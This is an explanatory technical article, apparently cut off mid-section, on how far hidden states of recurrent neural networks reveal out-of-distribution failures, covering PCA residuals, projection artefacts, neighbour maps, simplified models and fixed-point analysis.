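# Reading out-of-distribution behaviour in recurrent neural networks from their hidden states

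## What hidden states can and cannot say about unfamiliar inputs

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, its **hidden state**, from each step to the next. Engineers use these networks on text, speech and sensor signals, and neuroscientists train them as models of brain circuits. Training sets the network's weights from a finite set of sequences, after which the weights are fixed and only the hidden state changes as the network runs. So when a trained network gives a wrong answer on an input unlike its training data, the hidden states are a natural place to look for the reason. Researchers plot them, measure how far they are from the usual ones and trace how they change over later steps. It is harder to determine whether any of this can warn of a wrong answer, and doing so requires specifying what exactly is unfamiliar.

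### Update, readout and trajectory

Two functions define the network. The update

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

combines the present hidden state h(t) with the present input x(t) and gives the next state. The readout turns a state into an output, often a list of scores, one for each possible answer, of which the highest wins. Both functions are the same at every step.

In the smallest networks one can write everything out. ARC's *AlgZoo*, in which the Alignment Research Center shares very small trained networks as test cases for interpretation, includes a family with the update

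h(t+1) = ReLU(W h(t) + V x(t)), h(0) = 0,

where W and V are matrices of weights and ReLU replaces every negative entry by zero. A third matrix turns the last state into scores. The smallest member has two hidden units and ten weights in all. Much larger models keep the same plan. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, study recurrent language models such as Mamba, and they point out that each output depends on the earlier part of the sequence only through the state. If two different histories lead to the same hidden state, the network will treat everything that follows in the same way.

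A hidden state with N numbers is a point in N-dimensional space, and each update moves the point. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2013) treated trained networks, one of them with 1,000 units, as dynamical systems and searched for the fixed points that organise this motion. A **trajectory** is the sequence of hidden states that one input produces. The **training states** are the hidden states that the network, once trained, visits on inputs from its training distribution. In practice, researchers have only a sample of these states, which they usually reduce to two or three dimensions with principal component analysis.

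### Kinds of shift

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution did not produce inputs of its kind, length or range. The novelty enters the network at different points for different OOD inputs.

The most studied case for recurrent networks is a sequence longer than those in training. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024) defines length generalisation as continuing to predict correctly on such sequences. Each input x(t) in a longer sequence may be ordinary, in which case only the state can be new. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu reason that words far into a text are much like words near its beginning, so they look for the cause of failure in the distribution of states.

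When values fall outside the trained range, the input itself is unfamiliar. In *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) use the example of a cannon whose firing logs cover launch velocities from 30 to 60, while the target requires 65. A task can also exceed its trained range in several variables at once. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained networks to compare two pulses with amplitudes between 2 and 10, separated by a delay of 5 to 24 steps, and then raised both the amplitudes and the delay.

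New combinations of familiar parts are another kind of unfamiliar input. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* keeps the length within the trained limit and tests combinations of elements that never occurred together in training. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) tests new combinations and length separately. On one held-out pair of operations, "swap" and "repeat", an LSTM got 40 per cent of the sequences right.

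Finally, the structure of the task may change, so that the rule linking inputs to right answers differs from the one in the training data. Ousherovitch and Wang describe a projectile under a gravitational constant of 25, with a known trajectory at 20 to work from. (They classify this as an out-of-range parameter, so the categories overlap.) If nothing in the input reveals the stronger gravity, the hidden states will be exactly those of an ordinary throw, and no reading of them could reveal that the output is wrong.

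### Unfamiliar input, unfamiliar state, wrong output

An input unlike the training data, an unusual hidden state and a wrong answer are easy to confuse with one another, but each can occur without the others.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish the inputs an image classifier gets right, which they call its scope, from the inputs that resemble its training data. The two sets only partly overlap. When they brightened test images in successive steps, accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent. At the first step, a detector that rejected every brightened image would have rejected about four correct answers for each wrong one. Even a perfect OOD detector would also miss the classifier's errors on images that resemble the training data.

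Recurrent networks, too, often perform well on unfamiliar inputs. *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025) tested them on 27 tasks that involved recognising formal languages with infinitely long strings. The networks were perfect or nearly perfect out of distribution on 25 of the tasks. On the other two, they averaged 79.1 per cent out of distribution, compared with 100 per cent in distribution.

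An unfamiliar input can produce a familiar internal state. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not rewarded the network for telling dogs from cats, and its internal features for the two largely coincided. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features lie from the training features relative to their spread, scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A recurrent update can merge inputs in the same way when the training task does not require the network to distinguish them.

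Unfamiliar hidden states and wrong outputs can each occur without the other, as two small examples show. Most readings of hidden states depend on a link between them.

### A state far away and an answer unchanged

Multiplying every input by 1,000 does not change the answer of a network of the AlgZoo form, which has ReLU units, a zero starting state and no bias terms (constants added at each step). Since ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c, the first state after the start, ReLU(V x(0)), becomes 1,000 times as large. If h(t) has grown by that factor, so has W h(t) + V x(t), and therefore so has h(t+1). By induction, all the hidden states and output scores are multiplied by 1,000, so the order of the scores stays the same.

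Real networks behave this way. ARC trained its family of networks to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, and multiplying all the numbers by 1,000 does not change that position. One member, with 432 weights, is right on 95.3 per cent of sequences of ordinary random numbers. Apart from rounding, it must be right on the same share of the enlarged sequences, although nearly all its states now lie far outside the region that training covered. Any measure of distance from that region would flag almost every enlarged sequence, including the roughly 95 per cent that the network gets right.

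Whether a stretched trajectory gives the right answer depends on the task as much as on the network. If the right answer depended on absolute size, such as whether the largest number exceeds 5, the same trajectory would leave the answer unchanged when it should have changed. The hidden states would be equally far from the training states in both tasks.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found a milder result in language models. After a short additional round of training, Mamba-2 worked well on texts far longer than those it was originally trained on, even though its states were larger at almost every position than those of the original model, which failed on such texts. They conclude that large states are not in themselves the problem. The comparison is less clean than the arithmetic above, because the additional training had exposed the model to large states, so they were not unfamiliar.

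### A state close by and a count lost

For the opposite case, consider a network with a single hidden unit that has to check whether a string consists of some number of "a"s followed by the same number of "b"s. It starts from 0. Each "a" changes h to (h+1)/2, which halves the distance to 1; each "b" changes h to 2h − 1, which doubles that distance and so undoes one "a" exactly. After n "a"s the state is 1 − 2^(−n), and after n "b"s more it is back at 0. The readout accepts the string if the final state lies within 1/4 of zero. With one "b" missing the state ends at 1/2, with one too many at −1, and the network rejects both. (El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, investigate exact counting in networks of a single ReLU cell.)

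Suppose training used strings with up to five "a"s, and the state when the string switches from "a" to "b" was at most 0.969. For a string with ten "a"s, that state is 0.999. This is closer to the state for five "a"s than the states for any two training counts are to each other, and the two points would nearly coincide on a plot.

Suppose the state at the turn from "a"s to "b"s is too low by 0.001, because of rounding or a slightly inaccurate trained weight. Every "b" doubles the error. After five "b"s it is 0.032, which is much too small to change the result for a count of five. After ten it is 1.02, and the network rejects a string it should accept. This happens because the states crowd together near 1. The states for nine and ten "a"s differ by less than 0.001, so the initial error is as large as one whole count.

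A network's hidden states can all stay close to states seen in training even when the input is unfamiliar and the output is wrong. For example, when the same faulty counter reads ten "a"s and nine "b"s, its final state should be 0.5, but the error brings it to −0.012, and the network accepts a string that it should reject. Every state along the way lies within 0.03 of some training state.

A distance measure does not capture what matters in this network, which is how strongly the update magnifies small differences and for how many steps. That information is in the weights and the input length, not in the cloud of training states. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) shows a more general obstacle for learners whose answers depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as a position or a count. For every training size, such a learner has a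 twin that acts identically in every situation the training inputs produce but answers differently on some longer input. The proof constructs the twin by changing the answers only where the quantity takes values that training never reached. Someone who sees only the training states cannot tell the two apart unless they know something about which one training tends to produce.

### Locating, explaining, predicting

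A reading of hidden states can serve three purposes, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

To **locate** an input is to report how far it takes the hidden state from the training states, in which direction, and starting at which step. This description is correct if the measurement is correct, but it implies nothing about the output.

To **explain** a failure by the hidden state is to claim that the state's position caused it. The natural test is to change the position and see whether the failure goes away. In the faulty counter, adding 0.001 to the state at the turn and changing nothing else corrects the count, so the explanation passes this test even though the position had looked unremarkable.

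**Predicting** failure means identifying which inputs or networks will fail before anyone has seen the outputs. It does not require explaining why they fail. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 Transformers, which use attention over the whole input instead of carrying a state, to judge strings of parentheses. The training strings fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring proper nesting. Attention patterns on training-like strings predicted which rule a network would follow where the rules disagree, even for networks held out from the analysis. The researchers then removed the patterns by forcing attention to spread evenly. Removing one common type raised accuracy under the nesting rule, so that pattern had predicted the rule while working against it. Removing attention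 patterns also lowered accuracy on training-like strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, despite large effects on unfamiliar ones, so an intervention on familiar inputs is a poor check on an explanation of out-of-distribution failure.

### What a fair test of prediction needs

*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, argues that interpretability claims should be treated as scientific hypotheses that predict when a model will generalise and when it will fail. For hidden states, this means choosing which states, distance measure and threshold to use before the failures are known. With hundreds of dimensions to choose from, someone who already knows the failures will nearly always find a direction that separates them from the successes.

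The test also needs networks or inputs that played no part in choosing the reading. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) do this well in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, again with image classifiers. They computed candidate measures from in-distribution data alone and used a large set of their own training runs to pick the promising ones. They then tried these on 20 publicly available architectures, each with two sets of weights. The newer weights always had higher ordinary accuracy, but the geometric measures were a more reliable guide than accuracy to which set would transfer better to new classes.

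Last, the reading has to beat a simple baseline, usually output confidence, which is the highest probability that a classifier assigns to any answer. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that elaborate alternatives rarely outperform such simple scores at detecting errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that methods tuned to detect OOD inputs generally do worse at detecting failures. But confidence can also mislead. In the scaling example, a lead of 0.01 between the two best scores becomes a lead of 10, and the usual conversion into probabilities then gives the top answer a probability near 1, whether it is right or wrong.

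In recurrent networks, input length is an even more obvious alternative explanation for a link between hidden-state distance and failure. If states drift steadily away from the training states as the input gets longer, and errors also become more common, distance will correlate with failure even if the two are otherwise unrelated. It is more informative to compare distances for failed and successful inputs of the same length.

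## Projecting hidden states into two or three dimensions

A hidden state with 150 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so researchers usually plot two or three of its coordinates from principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component is the direction along which a set of points varies most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. How well the plot locates an unfamiliar input depends on which states are used to compute the axes and on how the states vary in the dimensions left out.

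### Axes fitted to the training states

To see where an OOD input takes a network relative to its training states, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the trained network on inputs from its training distribution and store the hidden states.
2. Compute the mean m of these states and subtract it from each of them.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of the centred states. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.
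4. Make the two or three components with the largest eigenvalues the columns of a matrix U.
5. Run the network on the OOD input and plot UᵀT(h), where T(h) = h − m, for every state h of the trajectory, keeping the same m and the same U.
6. For each of these states, compute the **residual**

r(h) = ||(I − UUᵀ)(h − m)||.

The matrix UUᵀ projects the displacement h − m onto the plane of the plot, and I − UUᵀ gives the part that the plot leaves out. The residual r(h) is the length of that second part. The two parts are at right angles, so the squared distance of h from the mean is the squared distance visible in the plot plus r(h)². Ordinary states have residuals too, so it is useful to compare r(h) with the residuals of fresh inputs from the training distribution that were not used to fit the axes.

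The choice of states in the first step also matters. If the researcher stores only the last state of each sequence, states from the middle of an ordinary sequence may have large residuals because the fit included no states like them.

*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual conventions for deciding how many components to keep. The most common is to keep the smallest number that together account for a chosen share of the variance, typically 80, 90, 95 or 99 per cent. Another, the participation ratio, divides the square of the components' total variance by the sum of their squared variances, which gives an effective number of dimensions. Under all of these conventions, a direction counts as important if the training states vary along it.

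### Ten standard deviations out, at the centre of the plot

Suppose the training states have mean zero and variances of 4, 1 and 0.01 along three perpendicular axes. A plot of the first two axes keeps 5/5.01 of the variance, or 99.8 per cent. All four thresholds above give two components, and the participation ratio is about 1.5.

Now let an unfamiliar input push the hidden state to (0, 0, 1). In the plot this state sits at the centre, where it looks as ordinary as a state can. But the standard deviation along the third axis is only 0.1, so the state lies ten standard deviations out. The residual catches it: r(h) is 1, while about 95 per cent of training states would have a residual below 0.2 if they followed a normal distribution. (Mahalanobis distance gives the ten directly.)

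The weights determine whether this displacement matters. Suppose the readout computes a score of h₁ + 20h₃. On training inputs, the third coordinate then contributes as much variance to the score as the first, since 20² × 0.01 = 4, and the displaced state's score is 20 higher than the average. If neither the readout nor the update uses the third coordinate, the same displacement has no effect. PCA uses only the states, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

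A state can also be unfamiliar when its residual is zero. Suppose the training states form a circle in the plane of the plot, as they might in a network that tracks an angle. A state at the centre of the circle has no residual and coincides with the mean, even though training never produced anything near it. The plot shows this hole, which the residual and the distance from the mean both miss, but nobody can see such a hole in higher dimensions. Fadanni and colleagues point out that linear methods measure the flat space that encloses a set of states, which can have many more dimensions than the set itself if the set is curved. They trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, and an estimator designed for curved sets gave a consistently low dimension. Two or three flat axes may still not show everything, since a curved sheet with few dimensions can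 bend through many more.

### Why refitting the axes changes the question

Axes fitted to training states show how an unfamiliar trajectory looks in terms of ordinary variation. Refitting them with the OOD states included can make room for those states in the plot, but the axes then show the main variation in a mixture whose composition the researcher chooses.

If the example has as many OOD states as training states, with the same spread but all displaced by d along the third axis, the variance of the mixture along that axis is 0.01 + d²/4. For d = 1 it is 0.26, which is less than the variance of 1 along the second axis, so the refitted plot still hides the displacement. The displacement has to reach about 2, or twenty standard deviations, before the third axis replaces the second. If only one state in ten is OOD, it has to reach about 3.3. Whether the plot shows the displacement therefore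 depends on how many OOD inputs the researcher happened to include.

Fitting the axes to the OOD states alone is worse for judging how far they are from the training states. Subtracting their own mean removes any displacement they share, so the plot shows only how they differ from one another, which can still be useful.

### Orbits that grow with the noise

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) provide an example of an informative projection in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*. They trained recurrent networks to produce sequences with the same statistics as those from a hidden Markov model, which switches at random between a few unobserved states, each emitting symbols with its own probabilities. A network's only input was fresh Gaussian noise of variance 1 at each step, usually 100 numbers in the networks they examined closely. Its 150 ReLU units turned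 this noise into scores for three symbols.

Without input, trajectories from random starting states all converged to a single fixed point. With noise as input, they circulated in one direction around a closed orbit in the plane of the first two principal components. They stayed longest in slow regions, each of which favoured a particular symbol, and crossed quickly from one to the next. The researchers set the variance of the noise to 0.1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and drew contours around most of the hidden states at each level. In the networks trained on chains of two to five Markov states, the orbits kept their shape and grew as the noise rose. Two networks trained on more elaborate Markov models had several orbits, which the researchers separated with a second PCA for each pair of slow regions. These orbits grew in the same way.

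The printed equations show why the cloud of states keeps its shape. The update has the same form as in ARC's tiny networks, with no constant term, so from a starting state of zero the states again scale with the input. Noise of variance 4 is noise of variance 1 multiplied by 2, so the cloud must be a copy of the original at twice the size, in all 150 dimensions and not only in the plot. Torre and colleagues describe the radius as linear in the variance, but by the equation it grows with the square root. Linear and square-root growth are hard to tell apart by eye between variances of 1 and 4.

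By the same arithmetic, the output should also change in a way that the contours do not show. At a variance of 4 all the scores double too, so the leading symbol stays the same at each step. But the network draws its symbols at random, with odds that depend on the differences between scores. Doubling a lead of 1 raises the odds over a rival from about 2.7 to 1 to about 7.4 to 1, so the network should draw the leading symbol too often to match the Markov model. At a variance of 0.1 the scores shrink to about a third, the odds fall to about 1.4 to 1, and the leading symbol should appear too rarely, even though the states have moved inside the training orbit. The plot locates both shifts correctly, but a reader cannot tell from the orbit's size or its unchanged shape whether the output still matches the Markov model.

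### Bends and loops that PCA creates

The hidden states of one trajectory form a time series, and PCA can produce curves from a time series that correspond to nothing in the process behind it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked this out for a random walk in a great many dimensions, in which each step is independent of all the others. They found that the position of an n-step walk along its own kth principal component at time t is approximately

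√(2λₖ/n) cos(πkt/n),

where λₖ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Over the whole walk the first component completes half a cycle, the second a full cycle and the third one and a half. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola with its turning point exactly halfway through the walk. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions followed the predicted curves closely.

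Nothing in that walk turned round. The share of variance doesn't reveal the problem either, because the variance of the kth component falls off as 1/k², so the first two components keep about 76 per cent of the total. The walk has no simple structure, even though a plot that captures three quarters of the variance in a smooth curve looks like strong evidence of it.

Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) gives a similar warning about the kinds of signal neuroscientists record. If signals are smooth in time or space, or if the same brief event occurs at slightly different times in different recordings, the principal components can oscillate even though the signals do not. In a smooth signal, neighbouring moments resemble each other, so most of the variance consists of slow change. PCA finds waves of increasing frequency because they are an efficient set of perpendicular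 patterns for describing slow change.

In their published reply, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) support Shinn and extend the argument to other methods and kinds of data. Their example is three sets of points with identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. The components describe the structure of only the first set. Dyer and Kording think that more flexible methods can do better, but warn that these can overfit. They cite evidence that jPCA, a variant designed to look for rotation, finds rotation where none exists.

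For OOD inputs, the danger is greatest when a researcher runs a network on one very long sequence and fits PCA to that trajectory alone. If the state only drifts, the plot may show it leaving, turning and coming part of the way back, which the researcher could mistake for recovery. Choosing the axes beforehand gives some protection, because a random walk projected onto a fixed direction is a one-dimensional random walk, with no tendency to trace a cosine. Running the network for longer is another check, because the period of the artefact grows with the length of the recording, while the period of a real cycle need not.

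*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), which examines what networks learn about arithmetic and atomic nuclei, describes the signature of phantom oscillations, in which each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies account for more of the variance. A curve with this signature may still be meaningful. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses PCA to follow how networks change during training, and it treats the turning points in its plots as meaningful only because they agree with evidence from outside the plots, namely trends in the error on OOD inputs.

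Torre and colleagues also have such evidence for their loops. They identified two groups of three units that become active as the state leaves a slow region. When they silenced these units, the trajectory stayed trapped in its region, and when they doubled the units' activity, it overshot the next one. The network still switched between regions when they disturbed units outside the populations that feed this mechanism. An artefact of PCA would not explain why these few units control movement around the orbit.

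### Maps that preserve neighbours

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) are popular nonlinear methods. Both arrange points so that states close together in the full space mostly stay close together. This often makes groups easier to see than PCA does, but the distances between groups lose most of their meaning.

For each state, t-SNE gives every other state a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them. It chooses σ separately for each state so that all states have about the same effective number of neighbours, a number the user sets. It then represents the states as points on the page and moves them until weights computed from their positions match the original weights as closely as possible. Before normalisation, a state at a distance of 10σ has a weight of about e⁻⁵⁰ and one at 100σ has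 e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, both effectively zero. The weights therefore carry almost no information that the second state is ten times as far away as the first, and how far away they are drawn depends largely on the settings and the starting layout.

The adjustable σ can hide departures from training. If a lone OOD state lies far from all training states, the algorithm widens that state's σ until it has the usual number of neighbours, which then pull it towards them in the projection. UMAP can have a similar effect because it weights neighbours by exp(−(d − ρ)/σ), where ρ is the distance to the nearest one, so the nearest neighbour has a weight of 1 whether it is 0.1 away or 100. Many OOD states that resemble one another will usually form a separate cluster, but the gap around it is a poor measure of how far they are from training. With a low neighbour setting, either method can also split one continuous cloud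 into separate clusters.

Standard t-SNE has no formula for placing a new state on a finished map, so the whole map must be recomputed, which also moves the training states. UMAP can place new states on an existing map, but it starts from their nearest training neighbours, so it tends to put out-of-distribution states among the training states. PCA avoids this and requires fewer choices. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, a study of brain activity that travels around a ring, used PCA to track position on the ring because nonlinear methods require the researcher to select settings.

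A neighbour map is a reasonable way to notice that some OOD states form a group. To find out how far the group is from the training states, one has to measure the distance using the full hidden states.

### Simplified models that stop matching the original

Explaining a network from a low-dimensional plot means assuming that the network relies on the plotted coordinates. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified part of a trained model and checked whether it still behaved like the original on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their models were Transformers, not recurrent networks.

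The main experiments used two-layer models that read strings of nested brackets of 20 types, at most 10 deep in training. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers scored predictions for closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets. The original models were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, nearly perfect on new patterns, and correct about 75 per cent of the time on strings nested more deeply than those in training.

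The second layer finds the partner by comparing vectors, called keys and queries, for the positions in the string. Friedman and colleagues collected these vectors from 1,000 training sequences and simplified them in two ways. One kept only the leading directions from a singular value decomposition (SVD), which is closely related to PCA. The other grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. A third simplification used no data. It left the vectors unchanged but gave all of the layer's attention to the best match, whereas the original layer spreads some over other positions.

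With four of the 32 dimensions left, the SVD version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly, their predictions differed considerably. With eight dimensions, the SVD version did poorly at nesting depths of 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. Clustering also made the model generalise worse. Anyone using either simplified version to predict the original's behaviour would have expected failures that did not occur.

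The third simplification erred in the opposite direction, by being slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. It was faithful on every other test. In some cases the original gave the right bracket the most attention but still went wrong because it also attended to other brackets. The simplification removed that extra attention, so it did not reproduce the failure that a researcher would have wanted to foresee.

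The reduced vectors' errors suggest that they preserved coarse features, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or an even depth, but lost finer distinctions between depths. The coarse features are often enough for easy strings. Friedman and colleagues also suggest that the model may represent greater depths partly along directions that hardly matter at shallow ones, which an SVD of shallow strings would discard. Those directions would be a trained network's counterpart to the third axis in the earlier example. Friedman and colleagues offer this as a possible reading of their plots and did not establish it by experiment.

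The effect does not appear in every test. In four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code, the simplified versions matched the original better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference. The gap was widest for words that had already appeared in the same piece of code. When one part of the model that seems to copy such words was reduced to 16 dimensions, agreement with the original fell to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on the other languages. On SCAN, a set of artificial commands, there was no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and a small but consistent gap on longer sequences.

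Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the simplification to OOD data as well would help in some cases. They add that a feature can account for little variance and still be essential for generalisation, so PCA may discard it even when the sample contains it. A researcher who wants to predict failures on inputs nobody has seen yet does not have the OOD data in any case.

We can't infer anything about recurrent networks from the size of these gaps, but the reason for them applies to any projection fitted to training states. Recurrence can make the problem worse. Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time within a fixed number of layers, whereas a recurrent network feeds each state into the next update, so a small discarded difference can grow over many steps, as the error did in the one-unit counter. A direction that looks negligible at training lengths can therefore determine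 the network's behaviour on longer inputs.

The corresponding test for a recurrent network replaces the state h with m + UUᵀ(h − m) at every step, which keeps only what the plot shows, and lets the network continue from there. If this reduced network agrees with the original on training inputs, the next step is to run both on OOD inputs. If they fail on the same inputs and in the same way, the plotted dimensions are probably enough to account for the failures. If the reduced network succeeds where the original fails, the cause lies at least partly in the dimensions the plot leaves out.

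## Finding fixed points, slow regions and basins

With the input held constant, the network's update function gives the next state for every possible hidden state, including those that training never produced. PCA cannot show where the network will move a state next, because it uses only recorded hidden states. Sussillo and Barak's method first finds the states that the update leaves unchanged, or nearly so, and then examines the dynamics around them.

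### Searching for states that do not move

A fixed point satisfies F(h, x) = h for some constant input x. If it attracts from all sides, one can find it by running the network until the state settles. But a running network will almost never settle at a fixed point that repels in even one direction, and Sussillo and Barak wanted those as well, because they often lie between two possible outcomes. They therefore minimise

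q(h) = ½ ||F(h, x) − h||²,

which is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step. It is zero at fixed points of every kind and positive everywhere else. (They wrote it for networks in continuous time, with a velocity in place of F(h, x) − h, and remark that discrete networks present no difficulty.) The search goes as follows:

1. Choose an input x and hold it constant. If the task consists of brief pulses with silence between them, x is usually zero.
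2. Run the trained network on its task and take a random sample of the hidden states it visits as starting points.
3. From each starting point, let an optimiser change h so as to lower q, leaving the weights alone.
4. Count the end point as a true fixed point if q is zero to within the optimiser's tolerance, and merge duplicates. To collect slow points, stop as soon as q falls below a chosen cut-off.
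5. At each point found, compute the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives ∂Fᵢ/∂hⱼ, and its eigenvalues.

The optimiser sometimes stops at a minimum where q is above zero, which means the state is still moving. The gradient of q is (J − I)ᵀ(F(h, x) − h), so it can vanish at such a point only if J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Sussillo and Barak call such a point a ghost, because it can remain after two fixed points have merged and disappeared.

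Ghosts matter for long inputs because the state eventually drifts out of them. The update h → h + h² + 0.0001 has no fixed point, but at h = 0 it moves the state by only 0.0001. A state that starts at 0 reaches about 0.005 after 50 steps and has left the neighbourhood by step 200. A network that stored a value this way would pass every test on 50-step inputs and fail on 200-step inputs.

### Stable points, saddles and basins

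A small displacement δ from a fixed point h* becomes approximately Jδ after one step. Along an eigenvector of J, each step multiplies the displacement by the eigenvalue λ. A fixed point is **stable** if every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1. It is a **saddle point** if some magnitudes are below 1 and others above, so it attracts states along some directions and repels them along others. Complex eigenvalues make the displacement rotate as it grows or shrinks.

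A **line attractor** is a curve of fixed points with an eigenvalue of 1 along the curve and smaller ones across it. A state pushed off the curve returns to it, but a state pushed along the curve stays in its new position, so that position can store a continuous quantity. A **limit cycle** is a closed loop that the network goes round repeatedly and that nearby trajectories approach. The state never stops moving on the loop, so minimising q does not find it. The **basin** of an attractor is the set of starting states from which the network converges to it.

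A network with a single unit and the update h → tanh(2h) has three fixed points, at 0 and at about ±0.957. In one dimension, the Jacobian is the slope, 2(1 − tanh²(2h)). At 0 the slope is 2, so small displacements double and the point is unstable. At ±0.957 it is about 0.17, so each step shrinks a small displacement by more than four fifths and these points are stable. Starting from 0.01, the state takes about ten steps to reach 0.956. All positive states converge to the upper point and all negative states to the lower one, so the unstable point is the boundary between the two basins.

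The optimiser does not follow the network's own path. From h = 0.3, the network goes up to 0.957, but gradual descent on q goes down to 0, because q peaks at about 0.44. One therefore has to run the network to find which basin a state belongs to, since the end point of a search from that state is no guide.

Basins are hard to map in larger networks. *Basins of Attraction to Multiple Fixed Points in Discrete-time Hysteresis Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper on a deliberately simple kind of network, describes the analysis as difficult even for small systems. With hundreds of units, one can only run the network from a sample of states and record where each run ends.

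### How long a memory lasts

Suppose a network stores a signal as a displacement along a direction with eigenvalue 0.99. After 20 steps 82 per cent of the signal remains, after 69 steps half, and after 500 steps less than 1 per cent. If the readout needs at least a tenth of the original signal, the memory should fail after about 229 steps. We can make this forecast from the weights and the readout's requirements alone, without running a long sequence. It gives the length at which errors should begin, which is more specific than observing that they become more common with length.

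The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the eigenvalue, though, and an error of half a per cent can double it. The signal halves in 34 steps with an eigenvalue of 0.98, and in 138 steps with 0.995.

The same reasoning applies to an eigenvalue above 1. The one-unit counter from the first section has a fixed point at 1, which is stable with eigenvalue ½ while the input is "a" and unstable with eigenvalue 2 while it is "b". An error of 0.001 when the input switches from "a" to "b" therefore doubles with each "b" and exceeds the readout's tolerance of ¼ at the eighth, so the network should begin to reject correct strings at a count of eight.

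### A memory device, an oscillator and a moving average

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on three trained networks. The first, with 1,000 units, had to remember three bits. Each of its three inputs occasionally emitted a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. The researchers started 600 searches from states the network visited while its memory was changing, and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and trajectories that started next to them ran to the stable points on either side.

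To test whether the network used these saddles, Sussillo and Barak picked one transition and varied the pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the trajectory came closer to the saddle and eventually crossed into the other memory's basin. Training had used only full-sized pulses, so the intermediate ones were unfamiliar inputs, although they did not present them as a test of generalisation. Because of the saddle, a weak pulse leaves the old memory in place unless it carries the state past the boundary between the basins.

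The second network, with 200 units, received one of 51 constant inputs and had to produce a sine wave at the corresponding frequency. The searches had to include the constant input because the fixed points did not exist without it. Each oscillation had a fixed point in its middle with exactly two unstable directions. The linear approximation around that point rotated at very nearly the target frequency, even though the oscillation took place far from it. Sussillo and Barak checked the approximation by comparing the linear and quadratic terms in the expansion of the update. The linear term was at least twice as large on all 51 trajectories.

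The third network had 100 units and averaged the last two pulses it had received, which required it to remember two continuous values. A perfect solution would have a plane of fixed points. The trained network instead had a curved sheet of slow points with only two fixed points, one stable and the other unstable along one direction in the sheet. Drift along the sheet was negligible during an ordinary trial of about 30 seconds, but in 1,000-second runs started from points on the sheet, the stored values drifted visibly. Gaps that long between pulses should therefore produce wrong averages, and the flow on the sheet would show the direction of the error.

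They then replaced the network with linear systems, using the one for the nearest slow point at each moment. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing a new pulse and 0.074 for moving the previous value into its new place. This is a stronger test than a plot because the linear systems have to reproduce the computation. However, it covered only one pulse at a time, so it did not test whether errors accumulate over a long series.

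### Text classifiers that add up evidence

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four types of recurrent network on three collections of reviews. For each type, they searched from visited states with the input set to zero and found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve aligned with the readout. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the curve and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it.

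The linear approximation describes how the network stores a word. If J is the Jacobian with respect to the state and B the Jacobian with respect to the input, a word x read k steps before the end changes the final state by JᵏBx. For the slowest direction, this change is approximately

λᵏ (ℓ · Bx) r,

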